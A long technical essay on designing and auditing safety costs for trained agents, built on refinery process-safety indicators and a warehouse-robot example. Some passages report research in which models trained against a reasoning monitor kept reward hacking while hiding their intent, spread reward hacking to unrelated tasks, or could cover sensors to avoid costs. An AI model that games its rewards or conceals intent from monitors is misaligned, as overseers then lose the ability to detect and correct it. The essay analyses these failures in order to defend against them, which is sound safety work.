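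An inspector might similarly judge a chemical site safe because its tanks are almost empty. That is a good reason while they stay that way, but it doesn't show whether the valves work. If a model becomes able to do ten times as much damage and is as likely as before to act harmfully, its true harm rises tenfold while its score on a test of conduct stays the same.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person, is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow tenfold in a year. The length of a software task doesn't measure potential damage, but this growth suggests that a verdict based on limited capabilities could go out of date within months.

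Evaluators are also finding it harder to determine the limits of models' abilities. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on its abilities from the results. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success.

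METR had also relied partly on limited capabilities a year earlier, when its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that Anthropic has since raised its own rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and that it disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to guard against chemical and biological misuse. This gap resembles a refinery's corroded pipe more closely than anything in the conduct tests does, because a safeguard had stopped giving full protection and the everyday record did not reveal it.

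### Failure to generalise and damage from training

A harmful act by a model with good scores doesn't by itself show that optimising the scores caused the harm. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), who reviewed 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety in *EvalSafetyGap*, similarly argue that identifying a variant of Goodhart's law requires evidence of the mechanism, not just the symptom.

Vaid's results show a measure failing to generalise. The models had a good record when working alone and a bad one in teams, but their weights stayed fixed throughout, so the change came from the setting and not from further training. The cybersecurity incidents also involved conduct in an unusual setting, but nobody compared the same models before and after safety training, so we can't tell from them whether training made such conduct more or less likely. When Chen and colleagues' agents optimised a single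 benchmark, the gain didn't carry over, but that doesn't mean the model's other behaviour got worse.

The evidence that training can make a measure worse comes from experiments that trained models against a monitor. Vaid describes work by Baker and colleagues (2025), who used a monitor that read a model's written reasoning and could detect reward hacking. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and optimised strongly, the agents kept cheating, but their reasoning no longer revealed the intention. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that models can learn this concealment even when training penalises only their final actions, and can carry it over to unseen tasks. Similarly, Lee and colleagues' yes-or-no reward increased the harm that a safety model missed.

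Training can also spread bad conduct without any pressure on a safety measure. Vaid cites several studies, including one by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in which models that learned reward hacking on some tasks also did it on unrelated ones. The flaw in those cases was in how the tasks were graded, and a safety score that covered only the original tasks would have missed the reward hacking on other tasks.

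## Designing costs from several layers of evidence

After the Texas City explosion, the refining industry began to count leaks, demands on safety equipment and overdue inspections as well as injuries. A designer of safety costs can use the same approach, but differences between agents and refineries affect how well it works.

### How far the industrial comparison goes

Disasters involving refineries or trained agents are too rare to learn from directly, so people choose a frequent event that is easy to count and tie rewards to it. The count can then improve while pipes corrode or racks become less stable.

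The problem is worse for agents than for refinery workers, because an agent trained from scratch has no reason to avoid a harm that affects neither its reward nor its cost. Refinery workers don't want to be hurt, whatever the bonus scheme, so an operator who sees a bulging pipe has good reason to report it even if no indicator covers pipes. Language models may fall between the two, since they pick up some human habits from their training text.

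Engineers can also list most of the ways that material might escape from a plant, because pressure and corrosion follow known laws and the plant has a fixed set of vessels and pipes. A robot with a fixed body in a familiar building is fairly similar. Nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose agent that writes code and uses the internet.

Simulation lets an agent's designer get better evidence about rare accidents than a refinery manager, who can't stage explosions to study them. A warehouse robot can work a million simulated shifts. If a rack collapse has a 1 in 100,000 chance per shift, about ten will occur, provided that the simulator models the stability of racks. But the same speed makes optimisation much stronger. Managers might change their methods a few times a year in response to a bonus, whereas training tries millions of variations and reinforces whatever scores best, so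 the designer also needs better evidence.

### Four tiers of indicators

In 2007 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association, and the United Steelworkers union develop a standard for process safety indicators. API published the standard, API RP 754, in April 2010 and its third edition in April 2021. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* explains that companies using the standard sort indicators into four tiers. The first two are suitable for nationwide public reporting, and the other two are for use within each facility.

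The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an engineering body with more than 225 corporate members, publishes matching definitions. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) describes the tiers roughly as follows:

- *Tier 1* covers the most serious losses of containment. Examples are a release that kills a worker or causes an injury requiring time off, forces an official evacuation of the community, or exceeds a threshold quantity within any one hour. A fire that does at least $100,000 of damage also qualifies.
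- *Tier 2* covers similar events with milder consequences, such as a recordable injury, fire damage of at least $2,500 or a smaller release.
- *Tier 3* covers near misses and demands on safeguards, such as a relief valve that opens or a pressure that exceeds its safe limit.
- *Tier 4* covers how well the company looks after its safeguards. Keim, who testified for API, gave the examples of completing safety training on schedule and checking safety-critical equipment.

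A worker's fall from a ladder counts in Tier 1 or 2 only if the process directly contributed, for example through a chemical release that caused the fall. This keeps personal safety from dominating the figures the way it did at BP.

The 2021 edition also requires companies to score the severity of Tier 1 events. Each event gets up to 27 points in each of five categories, for a maximum of 135: health, fire damage, quantity released, effects on the community and environmental damage. Accidents with two or more deaths get the full 27 points for health, so the 15 deaths at Texas City would score the same in that category as two deaths.

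How quickly a material leaks also affects how the leak is counted. In an example from CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), a leak of ten barrels of petrol within an hour is a Tier 1 event. A leak of the same amount into the soil over two weeks is neither a Tier 1 nor a Tier 2 event, although a company may record it in Tier 3.

### A pair of indicators for each safeguard

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had already proposed a method that starts from the safeguards at a particular site. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006) recommends two kinds of indicator for each important safeguard. A lagging indicator shows whether the safeguard has failed. A leading indicator shows whether people are doing the work that keeps it effective.

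Suppose a pipe could burst because of wear. The method then works like this:

1. Identify the safeguard, which is a programme of inspection and maintenance.
2. Describe success: no safety-critical equipment fails because its parts have worn out.
3. Choose a lagging indicator, such as the number of failures due to wear.
4. Choose a leading indicator, such as the percentage of safety-critical equipment inspected on schedule.
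5. Set a tolerance for the leading indicator, beyond which senior managers must hear about the problem.

The management team sets the tolerance, because the person responsible for the inspections would have an interest in a lenient one.

A pair of leading and lagging indicators is most informative when the two conflict. If inspections are on schedule but equipment keeps wearing out, the inspection programme is probably ineffective. If inspections are late but nothing fails, HSE concludes that the leading indicator is probably too remote from whatever keeps the equipment safe. That inference is risky when failures are rare, because the company may have been lucky so far.

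A leading indicator is not automatically better than a lagging one. The panel that investigated BP's refineries criticised the company for relying on lagging indicators. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety*, replies that the problem with BP's injury rate was that it concerned the wrong hazard. A count of past leaks would also have been a lagging indicator, but it would have concerned the right one. For a trained agent too, the designer should check that a cost covers the dangerous mechanism before asking how early it gives warning.

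### Whether lower tiers predict higher ones

CCPS treats Tier 2 events as a leading indicator of Tier 1 events. This is more plausible than using sprains to predict explosions, because releases in both tiers begin with material escaping from equipment. However, the evidence for this kind of prediction comes mainly from other indicators.

In *Lagging or leading* (2020), Yorio, Haas and colleagues studied 24,910 US mines between 2006 and 2017, with 413 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year. After adjusting for hours worked, they found that each near miss raised the odds of a death in the following year by 3%, each injury with lost or restricted days by 2%, and each less serious reportable injury by 4%. Ten additional near misses would therefore raise the odds by about a third.

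Permanently disabling injuries did not significantly predict deaths, although they had been the best predictor in Yorio and Moore's earlier study of US mines. The two studies cover several of the same years, but the earlier one also adjusted for other kinds of incident. Near misses predicted deaths in both studies, so they are a more dependable warning than disabling injuries, though a weak one.

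Mines also reported 67% more near misses than otherwise expected after a year with a death. The mines may have become more dangerous, or a death may have made people more willing to report. CCPS notes that a rise in near-miss reports can be a sign of improvement, at least when a reporting programme is new.

Yorio and colleagues also describe Kongsvik and colleagues' study of 28 offshore oil and gas installations. Workers' views of how much priority safety received, which resemble a Tier 4 indicator, predicted incidents over the next 12 months. Incidents in the previous 12 months also predicted those views. The survey might therefore have measured workers' memory of recent incidents as well as the condition of the safeguards.

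None of these studies tests whether a plant's Tier 3 count predicts its later Tier 1 count. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, warns that neither lagging nor leading metrics necessarily predict future events. Whewell (2012), in *Performance Indicators*, gives an offshore regulator's view that a company has to base its indicators on its own major accident risks and controls. Likewise, a near miss is worth including in an agent's cost if the designer can explain how it could turn into severe harm.

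### Whether companies have gamed the tiers

A fall in the number of reported events can't settle this question, since changes in the definitions can produce the same fall.

Industry figures show how large the effect of definitions might be. AFPM, a trade association for US refiners and petrochemical companies, publishes the number of Tier 1 events per 200,000 hours of work:

| | 2012 | 2015 | 2016 | 2022 |
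|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refining | 0.0995 | 0.1038 | 0.0627 | 0.0682 |
| Petrochemicals | 0.0944 | 0.0931 | 0.0625 | 0.0672 |

Between 2012 and 2022, both rates fell by roughly 30%, but nearly all of the drop came between 2015 and 2016. API revised the thresholds for Tiers 1 and 2 in April 2016. In refining, the number of events fell from 164 to 102, which is too large a drop to be due to chance if events are independent. It is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the drop came from the new thresholds and how much from safer plants.

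The 2021 edition changed the definitions again, moving outdoor releases of strong acids and bases from Tier 1 to Tier 2 and dropping releases of moderate ones from Tier 2. CCPS explains that such releases had tended to do less damage than toxic or flammable ones, and acknowledges that the change may reduce the number of reported events without reducing the amount released.

A change in who reports can also affect a trend. CONCAWE (2013), a European oil industry body, reported that its members' event rate fell from 4.1 in 2009 to 1.7 in 2012. Meanwhile, the number of companies supplying data rose from 18 to 33, so the later rate covers a different group of companies.

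The companies being measured had a large say in the definitions, though none of this is evidence of deliberate gaming, and the revisions had technical reasons. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) notes that the drafting committee included no regulators, environmental groups or community leaders, although API had sought broad participation. The steelworkers' union took part in 10 of 11 meetings and calls on the first edition before it withdrew, according to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023).

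Agent designers can avoid this confusion more easily than refiners can. With complete logs, they can apply the old and new definitions of a cost to the same behaviour and see how much of an improvement comes from the change in definition.

### From tiers to costs

The table translates the four tiers into costs for the warehouse robot. The last column gives a weakness of each.

| Tier | What to record | Example for the robot | Weakness |
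|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Severe harm | Deaths, serious injuries, major damage | A rack collapses | Too rare to learn from outside a simulator |
| 2. Lesser harm | Minor injuries and damage | The robot bumps into a person | May have different causes from severe harm |
| 3. Near misses and exceeded limits | Emergency stops, readings outside safe limits | A stack exceeds the height limit | The robot may stay just inside a badly chosen limit |
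| 4. State of sensors and safeguards | Failed tests, blocked sensors, overdue checks | The robot works with a covered camera | A passed test may not mean that the safeguard works |

In the earlier example, only contacts carried a cost, and a budget of 2 per shift led training to favour policy B, which builds dangerously high stacks. Now suppose the designer adds a Tier 3 cost of 1 for each stack above a safe height, with a budget of 0. Policy B builds 40 such stacks per shift, while A and C build none.

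| Limits per shift | If the robot must follow one policy | If it can mix policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 contacts | B: reward 90, true harm 11 | Half A, half B: reward 95, true harm 7.05 |
| 2 contacts and no high stacks | C: reward 70, true harm 1.1 | Half A, half C: reward 85, true harm 2.1 |

The second limit excludes B without any rack having to collapse during training, because high stacks are common under B and can lead to a collapse. The limit also reduces the reward by 20 if the robot must follow a single policy, or by 10 if it can mix policies.

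With a looser limit of 4 high stacks, a robot that can mix policies would follow B on a tenth of its shifts. Its reward would rise from 85 to 87 and its true harm from 2.1 to about 3.1.

### Separate budgets or one weighted sum

A designer with m costs can give each one its own budget:

J₁(π) ≤ d₁, J₂(π) ≤ d₂, …, Jₘ(π) ≤ dₘ,

where Jᵢ(π) is the expected total of cost i. Or the designer can weight the costs and set one budget for the sum:

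w₁J₁(π) + w₂J₂(π) + … + wₘJₘ(π) ≤ d.

A weighted sum lets the agent trade one kind of cost for another at a rate set by the weights. If a contact has a weight of 1 and a high stack a weight of 0.01, policy B has a total cost of 1.4. That is within a budget of 2, so the robot goes back to building high stacks. If the robot must follow a single policy, any weight above 0.025 on high stacks would exclude B.

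The accurate weight in this example is about 0.25, because B's 40 high stacks add 9.9 units of expected harm. With that weight, the sum almost equals true harm, and a single budget is the better choice because it would let the robot build one high stack to avoid one contact, which reduces harm overall. A separate budget of 0 would forbid that trade.

Separate budgets are safer when the designer doesn't know the weights, because low contacts can't offset high stacks. But the designer must justify each budget instead of the weights, and the budgets may conflict. In training, each cost gets its own Lagrange multiplier.

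### Averages and worst cases

A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes, makes it harder for good shifts to offset a terrible one. If C is the total cost of an episode, then

CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of { ν + (1/α) E[max(C − ν, 0)] }.

The best value of ν is the cost at which the worst fraction of episodes begins, and the second term adds the average amount by which those episodes exceed it. When α is 1, CVaR is the ordinary average.

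Suppose the cost includes contacts and charges 10,000 for a collapse, and contacts follow a Poisson distribution. Policy B's expected cost is 11, about three and a half times A's. The average cost in the worst 1% of shifts (CVaR) is about 1,004 for B and 19 for A, a difference of more than fifty times. A designer whose priority is avoiding catastrophe could therefore distinguish the two policies more easily with CVaR than with expected cost.

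If the cost counts only contacts, however, the worst 1% of shifts average 8.5 contacts under A and 4.4 under B, so B still looks safer. CVaR also needs a lot of data, because 1,000 shifts provide only 10 in the worst 1%. Policy B has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 shifts without a collapse, and the estimate would then not reflect the danger even if the cost included collapses.

### Limits on every state

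Some conditions are dangerous enough that an agent should avoid them at every moment, however well it behaves otherwise. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, compare three kinds of constraint:

- *Per episode:* J_C(π) ≤ d. This suits quantities that add up, such as energy use.
- *Per step:* the expected cost at each step is at most ε. This is stricter, but it can come too late. A robot moving quickly towards a person may have a cost of 0 now and no way to stop in time.
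- *Per state, looking ahead:* Q_C(s, a) ≤ δ at every state the agent visits, where Q_C(s, a) is the expected discounted cost from then on if the agent takes action a in state s.

The designer can derive δ from ε, the limit on expected cost at each step. If γ is the discount factor and δ is at most εγᵀ, the expected cost stays within ε at each of the next T steps. To keep it below 0.01 for 20 steps with γ = 0.99, δ would have to be about 0.008. If the agent already looks far enough ahead to avoid an obstacle, looking further should not change its best action.

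Zhang and colleagues describe three ways to enforce such a limit, each with a drawback. The first replaces an unsafe action with a nearby safe one, which may reduce reward. The second switches to a recovery policy, which tends to be overcautious and can leave the agent stuck near the edge of the safe region. The third adds the limit to the training objective, but the trained agent may still break it. Their own method combines the first and third. A trained network proposes an action, and up to 20 small corrections then reduce the action's predicted future cost.

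Reachability analysis takes the idea further by asking whether an agent can stay safe whatever happens. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, write h(s) for the size of the violation in state s, with 0 meaning none. The value of a state is

V(s) = max over disturbances, min over actions, of the largest h(s_t) at any later time t.

If V(s) is 0, the agent can avoid every violation from that state, even under the worst disturbance in the model. Because V measures the largest violation instead of a total or an average, safe steps can't compensate for a dangerous one.

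Traditional methods calculate V on a grid and have been used in practice on systems with at most six dimensions. With 100 grid points per dimension, six dimensions require a trillion points, and a seventh multiplies that by 100. Newer methods learn an approximation of V and have worked with up to 112 dimensions, but the designer then has to check that the guarantee still holds for the approximation. Planning for the worst disturbance can also make the agent too cautious.

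For the warehouse robot, a per-state limit suits stack height and sensor condition, since good shifts don't offset the danger of operating with a blocked camera. A budget on expected cost is reasonable for minor contacts. If the simulator models collapses, the designer could add a CVaR limit on damage.

### Costs learned from feedback

People can often recognise dangerous behaviour that they would struggle to define in advance. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, use this to learn a cost. An evaluator watches recordings of the agent, divided into segments, and labels a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. The algorithm gives every state in the segment the same label. It then estimates the probability that action a in state s is safe as

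p(s, a) = g(s, a) / (g(s, a) + b(s, a)),

where g and b measure how often that state and action appear in safe and unsafe segments. If p is below one half, the learned cost is 1, and otherwise it is 0.

This method marks some safe states as unsafe. Suppose the robot passes a harmless loading door in 50 segments, and 30 of them also include a contact elsewhere. The estimate for the door is 20/50, or 0.4, so the robot incurs a cost for going near it. Shorter segments reduce this error, and labelling each state separately removes it, but both take more of the evaluator's time.

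The learned cost is never lower than the true cost if the evaluator never misses an unsafe state and the recordings cover every state. An unsafe state then appears only in unsafe segments, so its learned cost is always 1. A policy that stays within budget on the learned cost therefore also stays within budget on the true cost.

Chirra and colleagues tested the method on 11 benchmark tasks. In seven, it reached at least about 80% of the performance of the best run of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and the true cost. In one task, a simulated car drives in a circle and the evaluator labelled whole episodes. The car's average reward was 9.4, compared with 14.3 in the best run with the true cost, partly because the learned cost overestimated the true cost. Raising the budget recovered some of the reward, but the guarantee no longer holds if the increase is larger than the overestimate.

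The method also limits feedback to recordings with enough unfamiliar states, which kept the number of requests to about 1,950 in one comparison. A cost learned with the Point robot also transferred to the four-legged Doggo. Doggo's average cost was 37.3 against a budget of 40, and it earned slightly less reward than when trained on the true cost.

A script that knew the true cost supplied all the feedback in these experiments. Real evaluators make mistakes, some of which would break the guarantee. If an unsafe state appears in 100 segments and the evaluator overlooks the danger in 60 of them, p is 0.6 and the learned cost is 0. Asking only about unfamiliar states could leave such a mistake uncorrected, because the evaluator may not see the state again.

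Feedback could still help with the warehouse robot. A person who knows about racks could watch a recording and label a high stack unsafe long before one collapsed, but an evaluator told to watch for contacts might label the same recording safe.

### More measures, more to exploit

A new cost sometimes gives the agent another number to exploit, and a sceptic could add that every new limit makes the agent less useful. Adding a limit only removes policies, so the most harmful policy still allowed can't be worse than before. But training doesn't sample at random from the remaining policies, and the one it tends to produce can be more harmful than the one it would have produced without the limit.

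Suppose the robot could also follow policy D, which keeps stacks just below the height limit but puts the heaviest goods on top. D earns a reward of 88, makes 1 contact and has a 1 in 500 chance of a collapse, so its true harm is 21. If the robot must follow one policy and only contacts are limited, it chooses B, which has a harm of 11. Adding the height limit rules out B, so the robot chooses D and harm almost doubles. A limit on how close a stack is to tipping over would have worked better, because it covers both height and weight.

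Safeguards can create a similar problem. If the robot incurs a cost for each emergency stop, it could avoid this cost by slowing down near people or by covering the sensor that triggers the stop. HSE's pairing suggests limiting both the number of emergency stops and the time the robot works with a faulty sensor. The robot must not be able to influence the test for whether the sensor works.

CCPS recommends indicators that are independent of "pressure to achieve a specific outcome". A cost used in training can't meet that standard, because training applies that pressure. Designers therefore have a reason to leave some Tier 3 and Tier 4 measures out of training and use them only for monitoring. This matters most for near misses that the agent itself reports, since penalizing each report would teach it not to report them.

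Adding limits can make an agent less useful, but this loss is easier to measure. A limit that the agent would have met anyway doesn't reduce its reward. Several strict limits together can rule out every policy that does the job, as happened in most HASARD tasks when any violation ended the episode or brought a severe penalty. HSE advises companies to choose a few indicators for their main risks, partly because busy managers lose interest in a long list. That reason doesn't apply to an agent, but someone still has to justify and maintain each budget.

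Designers can also estimate how much reward a limit sacrifices by relaxing it slightly. In the original warehouse example, where the robot can mix policies A, B and C, each additional high stack allowed per shift adds 0.5 to the reward and about 0.25 to true harm. Designers can then decide whether the extra work is worth the extra danger.

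## Auditing a cost specification

A designer who combines several tiers of indicators can still leave out a hazard or trust a faulty sensor. An audit checks for such mistakes using evidence that the designer did not use to build the cost.

| Step | What the auditor needs | What the step produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the hazards | A description of the agent, its tasks and its surroundings, but not the cost | A list of hazards, each marked as covered, partly covered or not covered |
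| 2. Test the sensors | Events staged on purpose and a second way to observe them | A detection rate for each kind of event and condition |
| 3. Measure harm separately | A held-out measure and a random sample of behaviour | An estimate of true harm |
| 4. Compare cost with harm | Saved versions of the agent from the start of training to the end | The correlation and the average harm for each version |
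| 5. Search for the worst policy | A simulator, a measure of harm and the budget | The most harmful behaviour found within the budget |
| 6. Bound unseen events | A count of independent trials without the event | An upper limit on how often it happens |

### Listing hazards before reading the cost

An auditor who reads the cost specification first will tend to think of hazards it already covers. Two methods from industry help an auditor start from the system instead.

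In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team states what each part of a process is meant to do and then applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than". For example, the warehouse robot is meant to place goods on a rack. The team could use "more" to identify a stack that is too high, and "other than" to identify the wrong goods in the wrong place, such as the heaviest boxes on top. Policy D evaded the height limit by stacking boxes this way.

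System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control:

1. Name the losses to prevent, such as a death.
2. Name the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses.
3. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives each command and what feedback comes back.
4. For each command, ask whether it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon.
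5. Work out how each dangerous case could arise.

This can reveal accidents in which no part fails. If a supervisor stops the robot halfway through a lift, the stop button and the robot may both work correctly and still leave a heavy load hanging over an aisle.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a fictional AI company based on public documents. They rejected HAZOP because it assumes clearly defined parts with clear purposes, which is reasonable for a warehouse robot but much less so for an agent that can rewrite its developer's code. One of the eight hazards they identified was that safeguards might not match the model's actual abilities or autonomy. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that STPA can identify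 causes that less structured analysis may miss.

Once the list of hazards is complete, the auditor reads the cost and marks how fully it covers each one. The warehouse robot's original cost covers contact with people only partly, because a brush and a crushing blow both count as 1. It does not cover high stacks or goods left in front of a fire exit.

The list may be incomplete, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would plausibly produce different lists. An auditor can estimate how many hazards are missing by having two teams make lists separately. If one team lists 20 hazards, the other lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists, they have found 23 in total. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20 hazards, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all hazards, there are about 25, so about two are on neither list. The real total is probably higher, since a hazard that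 is obscure to one team is likely to be obscure to the other.

### Testing the sensors

The auditor stages each hazard marked as covered and checks whether it adds to the recorded cost. An overall detection rate isn't enough, because training can change which hazards occur.

Suppose the robot's bumper registers 95% of contacts at the front and 20% at the rear. In a week, an early version makes 30 front contacts and 10 rear ones, and the bumper registers about 30 of the 40. A later version reverses more often and makes 5 front contacts and 35 rear ones, and the bumper registers about 12. The recorded cost has fallen by about 60%, but the robot still touches people 40 times a week. An auditor who corrected the later figure using the early version's overall detection rate of 76% would estimate only 15 contacts.

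The auditor should test each side of the robot at realistic speeds, and repeat the tests under the conditions the final policy creates. Staged events can still differ from real ones. For example, a stationary padded dummy is easier to detect than a person who stumbles into the robot from behind.

A safeguard has to be identified before anyone can test it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), a report on the 2010 offshore blowout that killed 11 people, also describes conditions at BP's Texas City refinery. Four years after the explosion there, BP had still not finished identifying which alarms in each unit were critical to process safety.

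### Measuring harm with a held-out measure

Collapses are too rare to be the only held-out measure for the warehouse robot. A structural engineer could inspect the racks after a sample of shifts and estimate each rack's chance of collapsing. Multiplying that chance by the harm of a collapse gives the expected harm for each inspected shift, even if nothing fell.

The sample should be random, because inspecting only the shifts with the highest recorded cost can hide the problem. When the robot follows policy A on half its shifts and policy B on the other half, about 95% of the shifts with four or more contacts are A shifts, in which the stacks are low. An engineer who visited only after those shifts would rarely see a dangerous rack.

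A held-out measure can miss the same dangers as the cost, just as the safety models missed the same harmful answers. For example, an engineer who judges the racks from the robot's camera won't see anything the camera fails to capture.

The measure also becomes less reliable with use. If the designer revises the cost after every inspection and keeps the version the engineer likes best, the process will begin to favor stacks that look stable to the engineer, even if they are not. One precaution is to withhold a second measure, such as readings from load sensors under the racks, until the designer has chosen the final version.

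### Comparing cost and harm through training

The correlation in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking covers only the situations and actions that occur under a starting policy, because designers usually choose a proxy with some ordinary behaviour in mind. For a cost c and a harm h, it is

r = E[(c − c̄)(h − h̄)] / (σ_c σ_h),

where E is an average over those situations and actions, c̄ and h̄ are the average cost and harm, and σ_c and σ_h are their standard deviations. A value of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly. The formula puts no limit on how far they can differ in situations that the starting policy never reaches.

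In the traffic simulation, for example, speed no longer correlated with short commutes once the trained cars began stopping indefinitely on the slip road, which human drivers rarely do.

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition also requires the true reward to fall below the starting policy's, so an auditor has to check both the correlation and the average harm. The table shows what happens if training gradually moves the warehouse robot from policy A to policy B. Harm here means contacts plus the engineer's estimate for collapses.

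| Share of shifts under policy B | Contacts per shift | Harm per shift | Correlation between contacts and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 3.1 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 5.1 | −0.07 |
| 50% | 2 | 7.05 | −0.27 |
| 100% | 1 | 11 | 1.00 |

The correlation disappears while the robot mixes the policies, because the shifts with fewer contacts mostly have dangerous stacks. Once every shift follows policy B, all the racks are equally dangerous, so harm again varies only with contacts and the correlation returns to 1. An auditor who checked only the first and last versions would see a perfect correlation both times, although harm had more than tripled. Comparing average harm with that of the starting policy reveals the increase, and checking the versions in between shows when it began.

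The paper's remedy is to penalise the agent for departing from its starting policy, and the way the penalty measures departure affects how an auditor should compare versions. Laidlaw and colleagues penalise differences in how often the agent reaches each situation and takes each action there, whereas developers of language models usually penalise differences in the actions an agent chooses at each step. In the glucose simulation, if a policy gives slightly less insulin at every step, each action looks almost normal, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

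With the action penalty, the median true reward in that simulation was −74.8 thousand, slightly worse than the starting policy's −72.6 thousand. With the penalty on situations and actions, it was −47.6 thousand, close to the −43.4 thousand from training on the true reward. The gain was much smaller in the pandemic simulation, where the new penalty prevented a loss but closed only about a tenth of the gap between the starting policy and training on the true reward.

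The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language-model agents that work over many steps. An auditor of such an agent, or of the warehouse robot, should therefore examine the states its actions lead to. For example, a robot that repeatedly adds one more box to a stack can fill the warehouse with stacks that are one box too high, which is an unusual state even though each action is ordinary.

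### Searching for the most harmful policy within the budget

Checkpoints show only the policies that training happened to produce. To find out what the specification would permit, an auditor can train an agent in a simulator to do as much harm as possible without breaking the rules:

maximise J_H(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d and J_R(π) ≥ R₀.

R₀ is a minimum reward. Without it, the search might produce a robot that only pulls down racks. Ordinary training would be unlikely to produce such a robot because pulling down racks earns no reward.

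Of the robot's four policies, D is the most harmful one that meets the budget of 2 contacts and the minimum reward of 85. Its harm is 21, compared with 7.05 for the mixture of A and B that training would choose. The designer is therefore relying on training not to find D. Running this search before adding the limit on stack height would have shown the designer that D would still be allowed.

A harmful policy that stays within the cost budget proves that the specification has a gap. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the specification is sound, because the search may have stopped too soon or the measure of harm may leave something out. An engineer has to check each result, since the agent may exploit a flaw in the simulator and produce a disaster that couldn't happen in a real warehouse.

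Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, search for the worst true reward instead of the worst policy. For any policy, they ask which true reward would make it look worst while still having a correlation of r with the proxy under the starting policy. They then train the policy to do as well as possible in that worst case. If P is the policy's gain on the proxy and D is the χ² divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true reward is at least

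rP − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²),

with both gains in standard deviations. This bound and Laidlaw and colleagues' bound become positive at the same value of P, but above that value the new one is higher. With r = 0.9, D = 1 and P = 0.8, it guarantees a gain of 0.46 instead of 0.40.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in the same five settings. Policies trained with it did better in the worst case than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty, and about as well on the true reward. A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and braking. A designer can then use the worst-case weights to see which features a policy is most likely to exploit. This version lost some of its advantage when the true reward included features that the designer had not listed.

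Neither version can limit the damage in situations that the starting policy never reaches, because the measured correlation doesn't cover them. Liu and colleagues excluded runs that entered such situations from their worst-case scores and separately reported how much time the agent spent there. That is sensible for comparing algorithms, but an auditor worried about disasters should look at those runs first. The researchers used a classifier to recognise unfamiliar situations. They found none in the pandemic and glucose simulations, but note that the classifier may have missed rare ones.

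An auditor with a single finished agent can search for dangerous situations instead of dangerous policies. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts STPA to trained agents in this way. The analyst defines losses, hazards and constraints as usual, then experiments with the agent to find the paths to a loss, because a diagram of a neural network doesn't show them. The developer retrains the agent to address the findings, and the analysis starts again. Each round needs some new scenarios, because an agent may learn to handle the old ones without becoming safer in general.

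### Bounding what nobody has seen

After all this, the auditor may still have seen no collapse. If the chance of a collapse is p per shift and shifts are independent, the chance of seeing none in n shifts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The table applies this rule to the warehouse robot. A collapse does 10,000 units of harm, and its true rate under policy B is 1 in 1,000.

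| Shifts without a collapse | Upper limit on the collapse rate | Upper limit on harm from collapses, per shift | Chance of seeing no collapse under policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 30 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 5% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | Practically zero |

A thousand clean shifts therefore can't distinguish policy A from policy B, because the limit of 30 is well above the harm collapses cause under either policy. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel similarly warned that time without a process accident doesn't necessarily mean that all is well, and may make people complacent.

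To show that collapses are as rare as under policy A, the auditor would need 300,000 clean shifts. One robot working three shifts a day would take 274 years. A fleet of 300 would take about 11 months, but their shifts might not be independent. If all 300 robots work in similar buildings in mild weather, their shifts may give little evidence about what happens when a roof leaks onto cardboard boxes.

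Two other mistakes make the rule look stronger than it is. The first is carrying the count over after a policy update. Every update restarts the count, unless the auditor can show that it didn't affect stacking. The second is choosing a version by its test results. If a designer tests 20 versions for 1,000 shifts each, and all of them have a collapse rate of 1 in 1,000, about seven will have no collapses. The designer could pick any of the seven and truthfully report that it had no collapses in testing.

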